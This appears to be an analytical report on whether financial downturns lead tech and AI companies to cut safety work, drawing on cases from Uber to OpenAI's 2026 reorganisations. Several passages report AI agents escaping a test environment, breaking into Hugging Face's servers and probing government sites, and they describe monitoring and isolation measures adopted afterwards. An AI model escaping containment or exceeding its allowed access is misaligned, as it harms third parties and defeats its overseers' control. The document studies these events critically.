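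Meta says its newer AI systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports this claim alongside employees' descriptions of "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and of systems that misread nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both accounts could be right, because a system can do better on average and worse on the hard cases.

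These episodes are good evidence that companies cut some safety work early in a downturn, particularly research and planning, but weaker evidence that lack of money was the cause. A company that was only saving cash would have rehired when its profits returned, but Meta and TikTok cut more staff.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies resemble AI developers more closely, because they test unfinished systems among people who have not agreed to take part. Their industry's worst accident happened during a boom, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

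*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the details of the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and its own system did not brake hard in an emergency. Uber relied on the operator to do so, but she was looking at her phone. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which they traced to an "inadequate safety culture", and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

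Uber's self-driving unit employed nobody with a background in safety management. It had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and it put one operator in each car while other companies used two, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*. Uber had cut the number from two the previous autumn. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber's cars were struggling to travel 13 miles without human intervention, while those of Waymo, Google's sister company, averaged nearly 5,600 in California. Staff were also under pressure to prepare a smooth demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year but had no trouble finding investors, so haste threatened safety more than a shortage of money did.

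After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It put a second person back in the cars, restored Volvo's braking system and hired safety specialists. In August 2020 it promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). Four months later, after the pandemic had badly damaged its taxi business, Uber gave the unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company. Uber had spent about two years improving its safety organisation, but gave it up because it needed to save money.

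The wider bust came in 2022. Investors had expected driverless taxis within a few years, and rising interest rates made them less willing to wait. Embark, a self-driving truck company worth about $5 billion when it listed its shares in 2021, sold itself for $71 million in 2023. Argo AI closed in October 2022 after its main backers, Ford and Volkswagen, stopped funding it. Argo employed about 2,000 people and had begun running cars without drivers in Miami and Austin. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable driverless cars were a long way off.

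Argo's closure ended any danger from its test cars and removed a competitor. Ford then moved effort into driver assistance, which it could sell immediately and which steers and brakes while a person watches the road. In 2024 US regulators opened an investigation into Ford's hands-free system after two crashes that killed three people. Ford had sold that system since 2021, before Argo closed, so the closure did not create the risk. But a company under pressure to earn revenue may prefer a product that reaches many customers now, and total risk can rise even when the more ambitious project stops.

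Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), kept expanding after Argo closed. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise staff tried to show regulators a video, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

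California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident, and the company stopped all its driving. Its chief executive resigned, it dismissed 24 per cent of its staff that December, and it appointed its first chief safety officer in 2024. It later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise when it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. GM was still paying for rapid growth when the accident happened, so the bust did not cause it, but the bust did affect what followed. A more patient owner might have paid for Cruise to rebuild its reputation, whereas GM judged that competing would cost too much.

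Waymo survived, though it cut about 8 per cent of its staff in early 2023 and shelved its self-driving trucks that July. It kept its taxi service and raised $5.6 billion in 2024 in a round led by its parent, Alphabet. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million driverless miles, found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers would have produced over the same distance. Waymo's money probably helped, since it gave the company time to improve its system, and its managers chose to use that time for testing. But Google had started the project in 2009, years before most rivals, and Cruise had rich backers too.

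After Uber, Argo and Cruise dropped out, Waymo ran the only large driverless taxi service in the United States for a while. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox then opened their own services in 2025. A bust that removes rivals can therefore interrupt competition only briefly if the market still looks attractive and other companies have cash.

### The dot-com and telecoms crash

The Nasdaq Composite lost 78 per cent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Many internet start-ups ran out of money. Telephone and network companies had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to lay fibre-optic cable, partly because executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean nearly 2,000-fold growth in three years. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, found that it was doubling roughly once a year, or growing eightfold in three years. New equipment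 also let each strand carry far more data, so most of the new cable stayed unused.

In the telecoms bust of the early 2000s, the price of internet capacity collapsed. William Norton, who surveyed the industry, put the typical US price of a standard unit at $675 a month in 2000, $200 in 2002 and $5 in 2010. The network operator Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom, a larger rival, followed in July. That month, the head of the US telecoms regulator told Congress that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs. Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, shrank from more than 150,000 employees to about 35,000 in a few years, partly by splitting off divisions. By 2008, the owners of Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, had all but ended its basic research in physics. Research like this was hard to defend against creditors because its benefits were distant and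 widely shared, and the same is true of AI safety research.

Financial pressure also led some companies to falsify their accounts. WorldCom paid other networks to carry its calls, which was an ordinary running cost. It recorded billions of dollars of these payments as long-term investment, which spread the cost over many years and kept reported profits close to analysts' forecasts. The false accounting totaled about $11 billion. The fraud hurt investors and employees financially and was not a safety failure, but managers broke the rules where outsiders could not see, under the same pressure to meet forecasts that preceded extra injuries at the companies Caskey and Ozel studied.

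Customers mostly kept their service. WorldCom went on operating under court protection and left bankruptcy in 2004 with its debts reduced from about $41 billion to about $6 billion. Verizon then bought it, and another regional telephone company took over AT&T. Over several years, consolidation left fewer large networks. The overbuilding ruined its investors, but Google and others bought or rented the unused fibre cheaply, and low prices helped make YouTube and video streaming affordable. The comparison with AI is limited because fibre remains useful for decades, whereas AI chips age within a few years.

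The most encouraging example for people who expect companies to take more care in a slump also comes from this crash. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. For about two months that spring the company stopped most work on Windows while some 8,500 engineers learned to write safer code and searched for faults. Microsoft estimated the cost at $100 million, and the work delayed its next server system. Microsoft issued 24 serious security warnings in that system's first year, compared with 62 in its predecessor's first year. The comparison is Microsoft's own, and other changes may have contributed to the drop.

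### Railways and the AI winters

The British railway mania of the 1840s also ended with too much infrastructure and too little profit. Parliament approved more than 8,000 miles of new lines, companies never built about a third of them, and railway shares had lost roughly two-thirds of their value by 1850. Many companies then resisted paying for better signals and brakes, which Parliament did not make compulsory until 1889, within months of an accident near Armagh that killed about 80 people. Poor returns may have encouraged the resistance, but the crash cannot explain a forty-year delay.

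AI has had busts too, which researchers call AI winters. After the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review in 1973, the British government ended most of its support for AI research, and the US military cut its funding at around the same time. A second collapse followed in the late 1980s, when companies stopped buying specialised AI computers that ordinary machines could replace. Almost nobody was paid to make AI safe in either period, so there were no safety budgets to cut. Both winters show that a loss of funding can slow research for years. Many researchers who stayed turned to narrower problems and claims they could test, but this was caution about what they promised rather than about harm.

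### How much these cases can prove

A writer can easily choose busts that fit a conclusion. If companies were equally likely to become more or less careful in a bust, purely by chance, then ten busts would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least four examples of each. That would be enough to write a persuasive history in either direction. Solar panels in 2011 or cryptocurrency in 2022 would have been equally reasonable choices for this section, and might have supported a different conclusion.

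Fewer of these cases are independent than it seems, because the cuts at the social media companies and the closure of Argo followed the same rise in interest rates. Uber's crash happened in a boom, and Cruise's happened while its owner was still spending freely, so neither shows how a shortage of money affects testing. Survivors also get more attention, because Waymo and Microsoft kept publishing data about themselves while failed companies left few records.

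Comparing one company's decisions at different times avoids some of these problems. Microsoft put security ahead of its release schedule in 2002 and closed its ethics team in 2023, and it had tens of billions of dollars in cash on each occasion. In 2002 business customers were angry about computer worms that had spread through Microsoft's software, and no rival was close to replacing Windows, so the company stood to lose more by shipping insecure software than by delaying a release. In 2023 it saw a brief chance to take search revenue from Google, and the harms that worried its ethicists fell mostly on artists and the public. The stock market had slumped both times, so the slump does not explain why the company chose differently.

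## Have AI companies cut safety teams when money was tight?

Frontier developers such as Microsoft have mostly had plenty of money when they reorganised their safety teams. Between November 2023 and early October 2026, five developers broke up safety teams, lost safety staff or withdrew safety promises at least eleven times. None of the five developers seems to have been close to running out of cash.

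Headlines about a "disbanded" team can describe very different events. Staff may leave, so the company saves their wages but loses their knowledge. They may move to another department and continue the same work. Or they may keep their jobs and projects but lose authority, for example if they no longer have a guaranteed share of compute or a manager who reports directly to the chief executive.

| Date | Change | People who left | People who moved | Authority lost | Money at the time |
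|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Meta splits up its Responsible AI team | None known | Most of the team | Its own team | $11.6bn profit in the latest quarter |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | Both leaders and several others | The rest | A promised share of compute | Heavy losses, but $6.6bn raised five months later |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI dissolves AGI Readiness | Its leader | The rest | Its own team | $6.6bn raised three weeks earlier |
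| Apr 2025 | OpenAI's head of Preparedness steps down | None known | The leader | A single person in charge | $40bn funding round announced two weeks earlier |
| Jan 2026 | xAI loses safety staff | Three | None known | Unclear | $20bn raised the same month |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI dissolves Mission Alignment | None known | Six or seven | Its own team | A round under way that reached $122bn |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | None | None | A limit on its own training | $30bn raised the same month |
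| July 2026 | OpenAI puts safety under research | Head of safety systems | Safety teams, to a new boss | A separate reporting line | $122bn raised earlier in the year |
| July 2026 | OpenAI splits up Preparedness (disputed) | None known | The team | One team's overview of catastrophic risk | As above |
| Aug 2026 | Google moves its responsibility team | None known | About 90 | A place inside the AI laboratory | Up to $205bn of investment planned for 2026 |
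| About 1 Oct 2026 | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Three | None | Possibly, staff's freedom to speak | Seeking $30bn, with share prices near a record |

The list is incomplete. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* People bound by such agreements cannot easily tell a reporter that their team has lost its budget. Seven of the eleven entries concern OpenAI, perhaps because it reorganises more often than its rivals or has more employees who talk to journalists.

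### OpenAI before the summer of 2026

OpenAI was losing money when it dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, but it had little trouble attracting more. Its leaders had already changed its structure so that it could raise tens of billions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). However, it could not get chips fast enough to both serve its customers and train new models, and Fortune's sources said managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute.

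Of these changes, this one comes closest to a cut caused by scarcity. OpenAI had too little compute for both its safety researchers and its product teams, and the safety researchers went without. A developer short of cash would face a similar choice. The comparison is imperfect because a slump in demand could leave a developer with spare compute that it had already committed to pay for, and safety researchers might then get to use it.

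The departures that followed had other causes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about half of the company's long-term safety staff had left. He told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and was not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and the growing influence of the communications and lobbying departments. His doubts began before November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The events of that month were a struggle over control of the company, at a time when investors were eager to fund it.

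Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, a team that advised OpenAI on how well it and the world were prepared for AGI. He left in October 2024, saying that he wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI distributed his team among other departments. Without accusing OpenAI in particular, he wrote that AI companies would not necessarily give safety enough attention, because their private interests differ from society's and because it is hard for them to make believable promises or prove how safe they are, according to Fortune (2024). Rich companies have these problems too, so if Brundage is right, developers will cut corners even in good years. The closure of his own team in a good year for OpenAI is consistent with this.

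The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, lost its leader twice in its first two years. In July 2024 the company moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following April. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round two weeks earlier.

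Mission Alignment was a much smaller group that OpenAI created in September 2024 to explain its mission to staff and the public. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the group's six or seven members to other teams and made its leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. Closing the team probably had little effect on the risk of a serious accident, because its members did not test models or run safeguards.

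Two other departures in early 2026 had more to do with revenue. Researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February over OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to manipulation of users. In January OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI's next funding round reached $122 billion, so it was looking for new sources of income even while investors were still generous.

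### OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

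There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can see problems early, and a leader responsible for both groups can stop a training run without asking another department. But that leader also has to deliver better models. When a safety test threatens to delay one, the leader must weigh the delay against the danger while having a direct interest in avoiding the delay. Before the merger, the two sides could at least take their disagreement to someone above them both.

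The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, as part of streamlining before its initial public offering. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, points out that the two accounts describe largely the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks.

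Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the change saved OpenAI little or nothing in wages. But it probably left no single team to consider all the risks together, such as whether a model's skill at hacking would make its knowledge of biology more dangerous. The report was more damaging because, by its account, the change came only weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems.

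If the Financial Times was right about the motive, OpenAI was reorganising to appeal to investors rather than to cut costs. But the two motives are related, because OpenAI wanted to sell shares to the public when it expected to need far more money than it earned. A developer that must keep persuading investors may feel financial pressure long before its cash runs low.

People did lose their jobs around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe the violations.

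The researchers gave a different account in a public letter on 8 October and in later posts, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) summarised. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July break-in, and Korbak said talking to it was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

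Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because a researcher who cares about safety can still break a reasonable confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively against people who annoy it. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, for what it called a leak. Aschenbrenner says he had asked outside researchers to comment on a safety document that he believed contained nothing sensitive. His account is the main source for thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

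OpenAI almost certainly did not make the 2026 dismissals to save money, because three salaries are tiny compared with its losses. The greater harm to safety may come from the effect on the staff who remain. The researchers warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. A safety team that hesitates to speak to outside investigators will find fewer problems even if its budget stays the same.

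### Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Google is the clearest example of how a very rich company may still weaken a safety team. In August 2026 it moved about 90 people who worked on responsible AI from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says staff told managers that they would lose independence and know less about the models in development, and that Google refused some requests to stay in DeepMind's research groups. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) adds that some feared they would be less able to spot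 cybersecurity threats in new models.

Google said the 2026 move would help its responsibility teams shape safety across its products by bringing them closer together. In April 2024 it had given nearly the opposite reason for moving responsible AI staff into DeepMind, writing in *Building for our AI future* that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Either arrangement could work, but a team that tests for weapons risks needs early access to new models, and staff expected the 2026 move to reduce that access.

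The transfer came during a larger reorganisation. Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Google concentrated its AI leadership in California. Engineers told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind was losing some of its independence from the rest of the company. Alphabet had just reported record cloud results, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, and Google planned to invest up to $205 billion that year. If the 90 people were each paid $1 million, the total would be about 0.04 per cent of that investment.

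Competition explains the timing better. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes Google as struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google was also under pressure to deliver results quickly after delays to its models and the loss of prominent researchers. Google may have moved the responsibility team mainly so that its AI laboratory could concentrate on building models.

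Anthropic weakened a safety commitment without losing or moving any staff. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safety measures in place first. In February 2026 it replaced this with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and safety goals. It now promises a delay only if it thinks that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

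Kaplan's explanation for the change was competition, and Anthropic's finances are consistent with that. It had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion earlier the same month. The change saved no money at the time, since Anthropic was not in the middle of a pause, but it may matter more if the company ever runs short of cash. With $70 billion of bills due in twelve months, a long pause would be very expensive, and the old promise would have made it harder for managers to keep training anyway. Anthropic withdrew the promise while it could still afford to keep it, so a future board that wants to continue training will not have to break it.

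In the same month, Anthropic lost revenue by refusing to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance, so its leaders had not simply put income first. But the head of its safeguards research, Mrinank Sharma, also resigned in February. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* presented his departure and Hitzig's as signs that commercial pressure might be outweighing long-term safety commitments. When Anthropic sold shares that November, its critics made the lost pause commitment one of their main complaints.

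Cost-cutting did play a part at Meta. Layoffs in 2023 shrank its Responsible AI team, and that November, when Meta was highly profitable again, it split up the rest of the team and moved most members to generative AI teams. Like Microsoft, Meta first cut its team in a lean period and closed it later, when it wanted more people working on AI products. The company said it would keep investing in safe AI.

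The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is weaker. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of its small safety team had recently left, and that Musk had objected to restrictions on its image generator. Soon afterwards, users were making sexualised images of real people with the company's chatbot, Grok. In the same week, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The staff who left did not publicly blame the dispute, so a link between their departure and Musk's views is plausible but unconfirmed.

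### What developers added after the 2026 incidents

Developers also strengthened safety measures in 2026, mostly after accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later disclosed several break-ins by its own models during tests.

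On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It had isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet, and some work on its new Astra model could not restart until that work met the new rules. OpenAI let safety and alignment projects move to the secure systems first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described this as a shift of resources towards safety.

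OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Software now inspects the activity of its strongest models for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. Staff must pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the model use it covers. Monitoring a tenth of the company's computing would therefore add about 2 per cent to the total.

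By September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), so it was running safeguards on chips that it could have used to serve paying customers. In the 2024 shortage, it had reportedly refused chips to the Superalignment team. It probably acted differently this time because its own agents had just caused a public accident, whereas Superalignment was preparing for dangers that had not yet appeared. In the small model of one developer, a company that underestimates the chance of an accident takes too little care. The break-in presumably raised OpenAI's estimate of that chance.

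The delay may have cost more than the compute. OpenAI expected its yearly revenue to grow by $70 billion between 2026 and 2027. If a pause had postponed all of that growth by a month, the company would have lost about $6 billion in revenue, roughly thirty times the yearly pay of 200 researchers at $1 million each. The real loss was probably far smaller, since the pause covered only part of its training and existing products stayed on sale. But managers short of cash may refuse to accept this kind of cost.

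OpenAI paused training from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI called matching those industries an "aspirational north star".

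By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had begun using safety cases and required one review before staff could use a research model and another before public release. Advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These are OpenAI's own descriptions, and the value of a safety case depends on the people who are free to reject it.

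In November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let staff from four outside organisations, including METR, examine its work from inside the company as embedded assessors. The organisations publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had already let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release. Each team chose its own methods and assessed a particular ability or risk.

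Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement on 15 October. It gave six METR staff nearly the same access as employees and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can demand narrow redactions. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because banks must accept their regulators' examiners, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR.

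Embedded assessors cost a developer little money, so a cash shortage alone gives it little reason to remove them. The main risk is an embarrassing report, which could do more harm to a company trying to sell shares or reassure lenders. Assessors also depend on staff who will talk to them. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR about six weeks after dismissing a researcher who said the company had objected to his communication with METR.

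Some of these measures exist because of the law. In May 2026, before the break-in, OpenAI (2026) published a framework matching its safety practices to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code for general-purpose models. OpenAI said that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required. If money ran short, it could drop those practices without breaking the law, but it could face penalties for cutting the rest.

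OpenAI's spending on safeguards therefore rose in the same months that its safety staff lost some of their independence. Even an accurate budget would have shown only the improvement. Whether the public is safer depends partly on which change matters more, which is hard to judge from outside. Monitoring catches dangers that the company has decided to look for, so independent staff are more useful for those it has chosen not to look for.

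### Would scarcity have made things worse?

These cases are strong evidence that a developer can weaken its safety organisation without being short of money, so the closure of a safety team is not in itself a sign of financial trouble. Google was trying to catch up with its rivals, Anthropic did not want to be the only developer to stop, and OpenAI had several disputes with its own staff while it prepared to sell shares.

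But these cases cannot show that scarcity is harmless. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare how often developers weakened safety teams in financially good and bad years, and frontier developers had no bad years between 2023 and the autumn of 2026.

A shortage of money would probably make the existing pressures worse. A developer that is already behind its rivals has more reason to hurry when it has only months of cash left. OpenAI's postponed share sale also extends the period in which managers want to show investors a simple organisation and lower costs. Monitoring that uses a fifth as much compute as the work it covers is an obvious target for cuts when a company wants to improve its margins.

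Unhappy researchers would also lose bargaining power if several developers stopped hiring at once. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he joined Anthropic, a rival, within two weeks to lead similar research. In a slump, a researcher in his position might leave the field.

The earlier reorganisations may also make later cuts easier to hide. Closing Superalignment made headlines because the team had a name, famous leaders and a public promise of compute. If safety researchers are spread across many teams, each manager can leave a vacancy unfilled or give a project less compute, and no single decision looks like closing a team. The authority that safety teams lost when money was plentiful could therefore matter most when it is tight, although OpenAI's defenders could reply that research leaders are less likely to cut safety work they have made part of their own.

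The 2026 accidents, by contrast, give developers a reason to keep spending on some safety work. Developers can no longer treat a break-in by their own models as a remote possibility, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in November. A developer that saved money by relaxing its isolation of test systems would risk another lawsuit and another forced pause, so those controls now protect its revenue as well as outsiders. The incidents do much less to protect research on dangers that have not yet caused an accident, such as whether future models will deceive the people who test them.

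### Since the sell-off

OpenAI said on Friday 9 October that it had parted with the three researchers "last week", so it dismissed them a few days before the Nasdaq reached its record on 6 October, and before share prices fell. Between that record and 5 December 2026, no major news report described a frontier developer cutting safety staff to save money. The known changes in those two months, including OpenAI's embedded assessors and METR's access to Anthropic, added to safety work.

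These additions are weak evidence that developers protect safety when investors retreat, because most began before the retreat. The dismissed researchers had already urged OpenAI, in their October letter, to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. OpenAI kept that promise after cutting its fundraising target, which counts slightly in its favour.

Two months without a change is also too short a time to prove much. Eleven changes in about 35 months is roughly one every three months. If they happened at random at that rate, a two-month period would contain none about 53 per cent of the time. Even if a shortage of money had doubled the rate, there would be none about 28 per cent of the time. The calculation is rough because the changes came in clusters.

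Cuts also lag behind market downturns. In the last technology slump, the Nasdaq peaked in November 2021, and Microsoft shrank its ethics team eleven months later and closed it sixteen months after the peak. Snap increased its safety spending in 2022 and didn't cut it until 2023. A similar delay would put the first cuts at AI developers in the autumn of 2027. OpenAI could cut sooner because, unlike Microsoft then, it needs new money. Anthropic may cut later because its share sale raised money that lets it wait longer.

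OpenAI's estimate of how much compute monitoring takes may help outsiders notice a cut. It is one of the few safety figures that a developer published before its funding became difficult. If OpenAI later reported that monitoring took 10 per cent as much compute as the work it covered, outsiders could compare that with the estimate. They would still need to ask whether any fall came from better software or less checking.

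## Would the need for revenue bring rushed releases and price cuts?

A developer that needs cash can try to raise revenue as well as cut spending. It can lower prices to win customers, release products sooner, or find new sources of income such as advertising. Any of these could increase the risk to the public even if the safety budget stays the same.

### How idle chips lead to price cuts

A developer has to pay for the chips it owns or has contracted to rent, whether or not customers use them. When some chips are idle, it gains from any sale above running cost, which is the extra cost of answering one more request. If its rivals also have idle chips, and their models are about as good, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others. Prices then fall towards running cost, leaving little to pay for the chips, the researchers or the next model, so managers will look for savings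 that customers won't notice.

Some safety work fits that description because the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model. Classifiers, for example, are smaller programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a weapon. A customer with a harmless request gains nothing from the check and may be annoyed if it blocks the request by mistake.

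Suppose a request sells for $1.00 and costs $0.70 to run, and safety checks add $0.035. The checks take 12 per cent of the $0.30 margin. If competition pushes the price down to $0.80, the margin falls to $0.10 and the same checks take 35 per cent of it. Dropping them would raise the profit on each request by 13 per cent at the original price and by 54 per cent at the lower one. At prices between $0.70 and $0.735, the developer loses money on every request unless it drops the checks.

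The amount of compute the checks need varies a lot. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its classifiers to guard against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. In January 2026 it described a version that added about 1 per cent. In this version, a test of the model's internal activity that uses very little compute screens every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go to a classifier that uses more. The table applies both figures to the example.

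| Safety checks as a share of running cost | Cost per request | Share of margin at $1.00 | Share of margin at $0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.007 | 2% | 7% |
| 5% | $0.035 | 12% | 35% |
| 23.7% | $0.166 | 55% | 166% |

At $0.80, the developer would lose money on every request with the older classifiers, but the newer ones would add very little to its costs. Research that makes checks cheaper therefore helps developers keep them during a price war, although a developer short of money might cut that research too.

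The example also assumes that the developer could save or sell the compute that the checks use. If its chips are idle and nobody will rent them, dropping the checks saves only a little electricity. If chips are scarce, the same compute could serve 5 per cent more customers, so the checks cost $0.05 of lost sales per request instead of $0.035. A glut of chips lowers prices but also the cost of running checks. The checks are probably most at risk when margins are thin and the developer can still resell spare capacity or end a lease on it.

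### What happened to model prices

AI companies mostly charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen for years. A model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Investors were putting large sums into AI throughout that period, so falling prices alone don't indicate financial trouble.

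Prices for the leading models have moved less steadily. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for some of their main models, per million tokens of input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes).

| Date | OpenAI, input / output | Anthropic, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5: $1.25 / $10 | Opus 4.1: $15 / $75 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5: $5 / $30 | Opus 4.7: $5 / $25 |
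| Late July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $5 / $30 | Opus 5: $5 / $25 |
| Late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol: $2 / $10 | Opus 5.5: $4 / $20 |

OpenAI raised its prices before it cut them, and in September 2026 it still charged at least as much as it had for GPT-5 a year earlier, though for a much better model. The investor Tunguz argued in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (May 2026) that OpenAI had apparently been subsidising its flagship model and that real costs were rising.

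Many customers' bills rose as well. AI agents work through long tasks and use far more tokens than chatbots, so a developer that charges a flat monthly fee can lose money on its heaviest users. *The AI bubble, the bills, and the bans* (Constantin, 2026) listed the move to metered pricing, where the bill rises with use, among the strains that hit the industry in June. Under metering, if the price of a token halves but an agent uses four times as many, the bill doubles.

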